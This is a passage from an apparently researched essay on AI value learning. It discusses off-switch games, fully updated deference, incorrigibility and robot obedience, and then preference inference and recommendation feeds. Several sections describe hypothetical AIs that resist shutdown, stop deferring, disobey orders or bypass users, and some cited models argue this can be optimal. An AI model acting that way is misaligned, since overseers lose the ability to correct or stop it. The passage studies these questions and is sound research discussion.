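The first condition is a matter of degree, because the harm has to be large relative to the stakes, as with the hotels. Here it has to be more than 3. A penalty for disobeying people would work the same way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that agents who care about respecting human preferences are unlikely to be indifferent to whether they try to evade an order that expresses those preferences. This concern would give an agent a reason to comply even after it had learned everything it could. But the designers would have to build the concern into the objective and give it enough weight.

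Even if the second condition fails, people may not stay safe. An AI that can't read anyone without permission still values the information at 3 more than shutting down, so it would gain by persuading people to grant access. If they agree, it can read them and then stop deferring, which they never agreed to.

If the third condition fails, the AI still resists shutdown, but only to give people what they want. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much people value making the decision themselves, and on whether anyone could know beforehand that the estimate would be right, since it might be wrong even with unlimited data. Most of the debate over Yudkowsky's argument is about this condition.

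### Whether the argument defeats utility uncertainty

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied to the Astral Codex Ten post. He said that the AI could be certain of something so terrible only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal except filling the universe with paperclips in one of three colours. A sensible designer, he said, would start it with a weak prior, which spreads probability over many possible goals. It would converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He added that it can also anticipate that point and defend itself in advance.

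Russell also treated "do nothing, keep observing" as one more action in the off-switch game. The AI should announce it and let people veto it, unless it is sure what they will decide. He saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. His reply works if the AI takes a veto as evidence that observing would turn out worse for people than shutting down. The AI in Yudkowsky's example doesn't take it that way. When someone approaches the off switch, that AI learns only that the first candidate is wrong, and it remains confident that reading first is worth 10 under either of the others.

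Russell's third point was that small errors may not matter. If the AI's final goal gives people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they are probably much better off than they would be without the AI. But he measured the error by its effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky worries that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would produce a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything they care about. Astral Codex Ten thought the main question was whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

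The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov has argued that fully updated deference is not a strong objection to utility uncertainty. In the standard example, the AI gives the true human utility function a probability of zero, which no advocate of the approach would recommend. Vendrov instead assumes that the true function is one of the candidates. The AI then refuses to shut down because it believes that shutdown would be worse for people under every candidate. If that belief is right, people should want it to refuse. If the belief is mistaken, more capable AIs should make such mistakes less often. The remaining problems, which Vendrov considers serious, are a badly chosen prior and the risk that competition will favour AIs that act effectively over AIs with accurate beliefs. Vendrov doesn't claim that utility uncertainty solves alignment.

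Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the people who raise the objection don't expect anyone to get the prior right. They hoped for a machine that would accept correction even if its values were wrong, so that designers wouldn't have to solve value learning first. Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty can't provide this, because once the AI has seen all the evidence, the outcome depends on whether the learning procedure gives the right answer. Christiano added that this point may be far off, and that cognitive science might keep improving the learning procedure quickly enough to make it a useful stopgap.

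Vendrov answered that perhaps they now disagreed only about how best to explain the problem, and the two positions are close. An AI that stops deferring may do little harm if its learning procedure is sound, but if the procedure is flawed, the AI's initial uncertainty only delays the harm. Ignoring the flaw is reasonable when locating the problem, but an off switch is most needed when there is a flaw.

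### What obedience costs, and when it is worth the cost

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that decides in each round whether to follow a human's order. The robot learns the human's values only from her orders, which can be mistaken. The paper proves that an ideal robot, which acts on its average estimate of her values, never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys. The ideal robot obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake.

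In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that the human cared about, the robot obeyed her less and less as it learned. Eventually it followed only the orders that were best for her. The less rational she was, the more it eventually gained by disobeying, although her noisier orders made it slower to learn. A designer who requires permanent obedience therefore gives up this benefit.

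These results assume that the robot's model is correct. When the researchers removed features that the human cared about from the model, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more and still learned to do better than one that always obeyed. This bears on Russell's third point, because a robot that understands nearly everything a person values may still do better by obeying that person if its model leaves something out.

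Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards obedience for now and propose a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order were all it knew about the person's values. If too many orders fail the check, the robot's model of those values is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an error that this check would miss. Suppose the robot treats two different actions, one better than the other, as the same action. The human always orders the better one, so the robot's predictions appear perfect. When the trial period ends, the robot starts choosing the worse one. If the better action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders forever.

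Carey's main examples involve a sign error in the reward function. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the robot has a faulty reward function that scores the −50 as +54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she says, so 5% of the time she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to her average payoff. Since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average however well she plays.

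Giving the human an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty reward function values the risky action at either 2 or 54, and both are higher than the value of switching off. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human's best average payoff rises to 0.9, but the losses return if the robot can find a way around the switch. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failures as a sign error, and concludes that the off-switch theorems "are no substitute for a working shutdown button".

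One commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post pointed out that human mistakes needn't cause much trouble if the robot has an exact model of how people make them. Trouble comes when that model is wrong, or when the robot's prior leaves out what people actually value.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In all these models the human knows at least as much about the situation as the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human who shares the AI's payoff.

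In the main example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has code for the job, and only the AI knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Payoff from running legacy code | Payoff from running modern code |
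|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for the user's approval, she can't tell which code it has. She does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would lose 1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it would gain 2, for an expected payoff of 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. When it waits, she can infer that the code is modern, so she approves it only on version 2.0. This raises the expected payoff to 1.75, the best the two can do, so a perfectly rational user gets more from an AI that sometimes bypasses her.

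Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the AI always waits if she knows only the first digit of the version number. If she knows the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less.

Limited communication has similar effects. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the AI always waits, but almost never does once it can send one additional kind of message. In other games, restricting what the human can say makes the AI wait less. They don't know how often such cases arise in practice, and their model covers a single round in which approval carries no penalty. They also warn that the shared payoff may not capture everything the person cares about, so the best plan in the game isn't always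 best for her.

An AI can always defer to a human without loss if she knows everything relevant that it has observed. If the AI instead knows everything relevant that she has observed, it never needs to defer, even if she is perfectly rational. It could learn what she has observed by reading her directly or by asking her. Garber and colleagues prove that when her messages can convey everything she has observed, there is an optimal plan in which the AI never waits for her decision.

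## Why more data may not reveal what a person values

A machine that has stopped deferring does little harm if its final estimate of people's values is right. Researchers call a person's values identifiable from some kind of data if only one set of values fits once there is enough of that data. Values generally aren't identifiable from behaviour alone, even for a system that can predict everything the person will ever do.

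### Goals and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. It needs a behavioural model, a rule for how a person with a given reward function would act. The simplest model assumes that she always does what is best for her. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, the exponential rule used in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, under which she usually picks good options but sometimes makes mistakes. The algorithm searches for reward functions that would produce the observed behaviour under the model.

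Several reward functions usually fit a person's choices equally well. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes none of the person's choices. More data can remove some of the ambiguity that does matter. For example, a traveller who always takes the first train may like arriving early or dislike crowds, and seeing what she does when the first train is packed would help to show which. If people acted optimally, watching them in enough different settings would settle such questions.

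People don't act optimally, so their behaviour leaves it ambiguous what they value, and observing them in more settings won't necessarily remove the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which contains all her skills and biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

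Suppose a traveller always books the cheaper of two hotels. At least three explanations fit:

| Her planner | Her goal | What she books | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks whatever is best for her goal | To spend as little as possible | The cheaper hotel | The cheaper hotel |
| Picks whatever is worst for her goal | To spend as much as possible | The cheaper hotel | The dearer hotel |
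| Picks the cheaper hotel whatever her goal | None | The cheaper hotel | Either |

All three predict the same bookings, however many the assistant observes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the same problem arises for any behaviour, however complicated. A reward function that gives 1 for doing exactly what the person would do in each situation and 0 for anything else always fits when paired with a planner that picks the highest reward. The behaviour stays the same if the rewards are negated and the planner picks the lowest instead. Every possible reward function fits if the planner is strange enough. So whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

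### Why simplicity doesn't choose

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that contains a planner and a reward function can compute the behaviour in one more step, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The strange pairs come close to this minimum, because a few extra instructions are enough to build them from the behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what someone wants from the opposite. In a talk on the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would mean that every decision anyone has ever made was the best one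 available.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the strange ones. It would have to describe every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture is less secure, because if brains really do produce behaviour by combining goals with biases, the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain both. Even then, the reversed pair would be about as short.

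In physics this kind of tie is harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, describes a hypothetical theory of gravity that makes the same predictions as an accepted one. No observation could change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter because either theory would serve equally well for prediction. A value learner, however, also acts on the reward function it has inferred, and if that is the reversed one, it books the more expensive hotel.

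### Whether ordinary assumptions are enough

Nobody would take the second row of the table seriously. People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share some assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A designer could rule out the second row by building in the assumption that people don't systematically do the opposite of what they want.

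This reply works for the absurd explanations, but less well for those that mix sense and habit, such as that the traveller cares about price but chooses her neighbourhood out of routine. People's judgements also diverge when the question is hard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So an assistant can use ordinary assumptions to infer that its user isn't trying to waste money, but probably not to determine whether someone who keeps breaking a resolution to quit smoking wants the cigarette.

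The assumptions also have to come from people. A system that uses them relies on somebody's opinion about what counts as a mistake, even if it never asks its user a question.

### When the model of people is wrong

Designers can also build in the wrong assumptions. Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth isn't among the possibilities it allows. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of this fault, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Avoiding it would require a complete account of how preferences lead to actions, which would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

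In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans illustrated the effect of such a fault with an example. Alice has nine days to write a paper. She cares about it, but she procrastinates and writes it on the last day. One algorithm models her as acting optimally apart from random slips. Under that model, she would start at once if she cared, so after six days the algorithm assigns a very high probability to the paper not being worth the effort to her. When she finally writes it, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because the algorithm now attributes her behavior over the whole nine days to noise. A second algorithm allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

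A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows where the false confidence comes from. Suppose an algorithm assumes that people who care about a task put it off on half of all days, and people who don't care put it off on 90% of them. Each day of delay then multiplies the odds that Alice doesn't care by 1.8. Even odds become 34 to 1 after six days and more than 100,000 to 1 after 20. But if procrastinators who care also put tasks off on 90% of days, the delays are no evidence that she doesn't care. An assistant that acted on day six might remove the paper from her calendar before she had a chance to prove it wrong.

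Good predictions don't guarantee a good model either. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. An algorithm that infers she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. An algorithm that correctly identifies her goal but makes a few small errors about how she pursues it may score lower, so training for accuracy could favour the one that is wrong about what she values.

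*Human irrationality (2021)* compares two sources of error in inferring people's preferences: their irrationality and wrong assumptions about it. In its simulations, an algorithm given a correct model of a person's bias could usually still infer her preferences, and some biases even made them easier to infer. The errors were far larger when the algorithm treated every bias as random mistakes. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away, and the algorithm infers that the small one is nearly as valuable.

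Researchers disagree about how accurate a model has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that tiny errors in the model can cause huge errors in the inferred reward, but only by constructing a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the moments the algorithm observes. Under a further assumption, they prove a reassuring limit:

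average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average gap between the model and the person's behaviour

The number c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward estimate moves away from the best one. If c is well above zero, a better model of people reliably reduces the worst error. In the paper's experiments, which included people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small modelling errors didn't lead to large reward errors.

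However, if several reward functions fit equally well, c is zero and the limit disappears, so the guarantee assumes that the identifiability problem is already solved. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also object to measuring errors by the distance between rewards. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close, but someone would pursue an outcome with the first and avoid an outcome with the second. They instead use a measure based on how reward functions rank courses of action, and find that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Hong and colleagues' result is encouraging for narrow tasks where designers know which few features matter, but it gives much less reason for confidence about a person's values as a whole.

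### Whether looking inside the brain would help

Behaviour might fit two opposite goals when the process behind it fits only one. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a full house that only four tens could beat. Her opponent has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him, have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens, and be letting him win to flatter him. Her reasoning would distinguish the two goals. If she wants his money, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, but if she wants to seduce him, she estimates them from his manner and calls if they are bad.

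A brain scan would provide more evidence about what a person values, but it would still need interpreting. The variable names in a computer program might show which parts are beliefs, preferences or biases, if they mean what they seem to mean, but neurons don't have names. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong in an online discussion whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a rule for extracting beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Armstrong promised a post on the question.

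*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) offers one proposal for what to look for. It draws on reinforcement learning, where reward is what an agent receives now and value is the reward it expects to follow from a situation. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts covering situations that have brought reward in the past, and that the brain stores their value at least partly as good or bad feeling. As this predicts, feelings about an outcome do spread to the situations that led to it. Someone attacked on a particular street may come to dread walking there, much as a learning program lowers the value of situations that lead to a bad outcome.

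This would let a system make distinctions that behaviour alone doesn't reveal. When researchers tell three-year-olds that they will get the treats on whichever tray they don't point at, the children often point at the fuller tray. An observer would infer that they prefer fewer treats. The brain also has distinct processes for wanting something and liking it, so a person can crave what she doesn't enjoy. Sotala gives liking priority over wanting, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, and it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say the data can't provide.

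In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) use neuroscience more modestly. They break human values down into emotional drives shared with other mammals, such as attachment and playfulness, together with human cognition and several thousand years of culture. An AI that started with the shared drives as its first guess might need fewer observations of people, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. It would still have to learn everything that culture and personal history have added.

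A deeper objection is that a desire may depend partly on things outside the head. A thermostat, for example, can have a metal strip that bends as the room warms and flips a switch. If the switch turns off a heater, the thermostat keeps the room from getting too hot. If it turns off an air conditioner, the thermostat lets a warm room get hotter and keeps cooling a cold one. Examining the strip alone could not show which appliance the switch controls. Likewise, two people could have very similar brain activity when they think of home, even though they want to return to different houses.

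One answer is that the brain contains a description, such as "the place where I grew up", which determines the desire. A scan could in principle find that description, but the system would still need knowledge of the world to work out which house it refers to. An AI would usually have access to both the scan and that knowledge, so the objection counts only against relying on a scan alone.

### People who are still finding out what they want

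All these methods assume that the person already has the values the system is trying to infer. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study someone who is still discovering them. She faces several slot machines and doesn't know how often each pays. In each round she chooses a machine, and a robot then plays either that one or another. She sees whether the machine pays, but the robot sees only her choices.

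One simple strategy for the human is to stay with a machine after a win and switch at random after a loss. On her own she would do badly, because she would never stop leaving the best machine when it lost. But the robot can infer from her choices exactly whether the last play won, so it can keep count and play as well as someone who saw every result. In simulations with four machines and 50 rounds, this pair lost 3.5 compared with always playing the best machine, while the best player without help lost 3.2.

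A more sophisticated strategy is to pick each machine in proportion to the chance that it is the best. A player who does this finds the best machine in the long run, but her random choices reveal less about what she has seen. The robot's help added only 0.6 to her winnings, compared with 3.75 when she used the simple strategy. People who do better alone aren't always easier to help, because helping them depends on how much the robot can learn from their choices.

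The robot also has to account for the fact that she is learning. If it assumes that she already knows the best machine and occasionally makes a mistake, its help leaves the simple player 1.97 worse off than if it had left her alone. For three of the five learning strategies that Chan and colleagues tested, this wrong assumption left the robot with a worse estimate of the machines after five choices than before the first. The players were simulated, and real people may learn differently.

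In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer could learn by watching such a person indefinitely. They assume only that her average loss per round eventually shrinks to zero. The observer can learn which option is best for her by noting what she did last, but they prove that no method can guarantee learning how much she values the others. A traveller who has settled on hotel A may never show whether B is nearly as good or unbearable, which is what the assistant needs to know when A is full. If she instead keeps making mistakes according to the exponential rule, with worse mistakes less often, the observer can infer her full set of values from how often she makes each one, provided it knows how error-prone she is.

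A person may also have no fixed values to recover. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality (2026)* argues that experience and social life continually reshape preferences, and that acting like a rational maximiser is a habit people learn from those around them. The paper presents this theory as simpler because it doesn't need a separate utility function for every context. That argument relies on the same preference for simplicity that fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite, so it may not settle the question. But if preferences do change this way, old receipts could reflect what the traveller used to prefer.

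### Inferring values from other values

Much of what people care about never shows in their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that he would hate to have a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had the chance to run away from one. Other people can easily predict this because they know he values his health. He argues that AI systems should likewise infer values from other values as well as from behaviour.

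His formula adds up what an outcome is worth for its own sake and what it contributes to everything else the person cares about:

value of an outcome = its value in itself + sum of the differences it makes to the expected value of other outcomes

Suppose Miriam rates catching flu at −10 and believes that vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 1.5 to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. A standard algorithm, given data showing that she got the injection, might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then wrongly predict that she would want the injection even if she were already immune.

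De Font-Reaulx thinks this makes human values far more predictable than researchers usually assume, even for events that have never happened. People would oppose a new kind of catastrophe because it would destroy most of what they already care about. The argument is convincing for outcomes that are bad in nearly every respect. It is less useful when two basic values conflict, and an error about a basic value would affect everything inferred from it. The method also requires knowing what people believe. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because he falsely thinks it is harmless.

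### What asking adds, and where it fails

An assistant can learn things by asking that it can't learn by observing. Before hotel A is ever full, it can ask the traveller how she would feel about hotel B. It can ask whether a booking was a mistake, which directly addresses whether the choice reflected her goals or an error. It can also ask why. Miriam's answer, that she doesn't want flu, reveals a connection between two values that would otherwise take many observations to find.

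Answers are behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to them too. Someone who wanted the more expensive hotel and always said the opposite of what she meant would give the same answers as an honest person who wanted the cheaper one. To learn from an answer, a system has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth. But this assumes much less than a full theory of how people act does, and the person can correct a misunderstanding when she notices one.

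Answers also depend on how questions are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which reordering the questions changed what people said about their values. In another study, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. People also tend to overlook their own biases, so asking them how irrational they are doesn't solve the problem.

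*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)* points out that researchers who collect preference data often force people to choose between options they can't compare. A traveller torn between a quiet hotel and one near her friends may choose one for a secondary reason, or more or less at random, and the system would record her choice as a preference. Letting her say "I can't compare them" would avoid this error.

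People may also answer strategically. In an assistance game, the human has no reason to lie, because she and the robot share the same goal. But an assistant that books dinner for two friends has to weigh their preferences against each other, and the friend who exaggerates her dislike of Italian food may get her way. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any voting rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings of three or more possible outcomes sometimes rewards a voter for ranking them insincerely, unless one person's ranking always decides the winner. Reading people's behaviour only partly solves the problem, since people who know that an assistant is watching can change how they act to influence it.

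A system could try to correct for these faults. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality (2026)* drops the usual assumption that people's judgements are equally reliable in every context, and reports that this improves the learned reward even when the system detects biases imperfectly. It also warns of paternalism when a language model decides what is true despite a person's explicit feedback. An assistant that discounts the traveller's answer because it thinks she is biased is again relying on its own reading of her.

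## What recommendation feeds infer from clicks and viewing

Social media feeds already mostly infer what people want to see and seldom ask them. They rely on interaction logs, the stored records of what each user clicked on, watched, liked or replied to. Platforms have done this for well over a decade, so researchers can check what these systems get right and wrong about their users.

### From a click to a ranking

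Users of Twitter, now called X, write around 400 million posts a day, and each of them reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A platform therefore removes illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user, and ranks them. In the code that X released in 2026, the candidates come from accounts the user follows and from a search of the rest of the platform. A model predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each post, and the system combines these predictions into a score:

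score of a post = sum over actions of [ weight of the action × P(user takes that action on the post) ]

Twitter's published weights counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.135, or about 0.24. If she has a 1% chance of liking a post that insults a politician she admires and a 3% chance of replying to it, that post scores 0.82. It ranks above the photo because the formula doesn't account for why she would reply.

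Platforms try to choose weights that keep people coming back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Participants thought actions that took more effort or intention, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were usually better for retention than quick ones. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and added viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but more users stayed in the long run. So a weight mostly reflects what an action is worth to the platform, which may differ from what the action reveals about the user's values.

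Several people with long experience working at and studying platforms argue in Lawfare that engagement alone doesn't explain how these systems work. Ranking formulas can contain hundreds of other terms, including penalties for clickbait. Facebook removed some of these quality terms for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. So even a company that cares only about retention has a reason not to recommend whatever gets clicks.

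### Why platforms rely on logs

Asking about every post would take far too much of people's time. For an audit of Twitter's feed, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, surveyed people about roughly 20 tweets each. According to their 2023 preprint, the survey took about half an hour and paid $10, or about 50 cents a tweet. A platform can ask its users without paying them, but it still has to interrupt them. Each decision about what to show next matters so little that an answer is rarely worth the interruption, as with the cheapest hotel bookings.

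Logs of user behavior also contain much more data than surveys. Likes and other interactions give Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, billions of examples to learn from. Its surveys on Facebook's short videos bring in thousands of answers a day, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026).

It is harder to compare the accuracy of engagement data and surveys. Someone who likes a photo of a singer at an awards show may care about the awards, the singer or her dress. Meta has found that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see less content like it. A small minority of users also produces most of the engagement, whereas a platform can survey people at random. But survey answers depend heavily on wording. Most people asked whether a post was worth their time choose 4 or 5 out of 5, so YouTube has used a scale that runs up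 to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a change it already wants to make.

A survey covers only a tiny share of posts, so the platform has to predict how people would have answered about the rest. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with people's real answers, which would explain only about 4% of the variation. Most of what a platform calls survey feedback is therefore also inferred, though the predictions are learned from real answers.

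Ranking posts by logged behavior increases the time people spend on a platform, which is what platforms want. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users' time fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. It is less clear whether the extra time spent on ranked feeds benefits users.

### When more engagement means less benefit

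*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self then reacts to each post, and if a post appeals to it, the user automatically moves on to the next one. The reflective self can decide whether to leave only when a post doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

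Each post is worth v on average to the reflective self until she has had enough, and nothing after that. Each post also takes time that she could have spent on something else worth W. After every post there is a probability q that she still wants more, and a probability p that the post hooks the impulsive self. If she opens the app at all, then on average:

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

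The first term in each line covers the posts she wanted to see, and the second covers those she saw because she couldn't stop. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| The feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Posts that hold her interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Posts that are harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Posts that are harder still to put down | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

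Both changes in the middle rows raise engagement from 5 posts to 9, but one nearly doubles her benefit and the other removes most of it. In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off by 4, so she stays away. If a platform kept making its posts harder to put down, engagement would rise to 10 posts a session, where she would get no benefit, and then fall abruptly to zero as she quit.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform in this model aims only to make its users happy. It fails because it treats long sessions as a sign of happiness. A browser add-on that re-ranked posts on a user's behalf would make the same mistake if her activity were its only evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. Posts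 that are hard to put down can also be more valuable to the user's reflective self, in which case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

Her return visits contain some information that session length doesn't, because her reflective self decides whether to return. But they show only that she expects a visit to be better than not visiting, so she would return to the feeds in both the second and third rows.

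The model also assumes that her real preferences are those of her reflective self, and that her impulsive self is an obstacle to them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind can't be inferred from behaviour. The assumption seems reasonable for someone who regrets how she spent her evening, but less so for someone who enjoys silly videos and would be embarrassed to admit it in a survey.

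### The audit of Twitter's feed

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement and stated preferences differ on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown similar tweets. Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 sets of responses.

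The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much each outcome varied in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses sadness | +0.22 |
| Author expresses anxiety | +0.23 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels sad | +0.09 |
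| Reader feels anxious | +0.12 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so their engagement revealed something about what they wanted. That inference failed on politics, where the algorithm chose angrier tweets that people wanted less. But the average rating of political tweets fell only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.47 on a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", so people still wanted most of them.

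The researchers then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who get the feed they ask for may therefore see less that challenges them. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

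This drawback might be smaller on a real platform, which could look for civil posts from the other side among millions of tweets instead of 20. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit measured their reactions to single tweets at one moment. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on polarisation.

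Epstein and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why the algorithm misreads people. In September and October 2024, they collected feeds from 715 American users of X, used a language model to label the basic values each post expressed, and compared these with the values users said they held. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

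Likes and reposts matched people's values in both parties, but replies barely did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply in order to argue, so a system that treats replies as a sign of interest will show them more posts they want to argue with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but the system weights them heavily, which could offset their small share. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. If they are right, X could infer its users' values more accurately from the same logs by giving likes more weight and replies less, although the researchers needed a survey to discover this.

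### Combining surveys with logs

Facebook now asks randomly chosen users of Reels, its short-video feed, a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and trains a small model to predict the answers from the main system's predictions of engagement. Judging by users' answers, 48.3% of the videos that Meta's older rules identified as matching a user's interests did match. The new model raised this to 63.2%. It also identified 66.1% of all the videos that matched, up from 45.4%.

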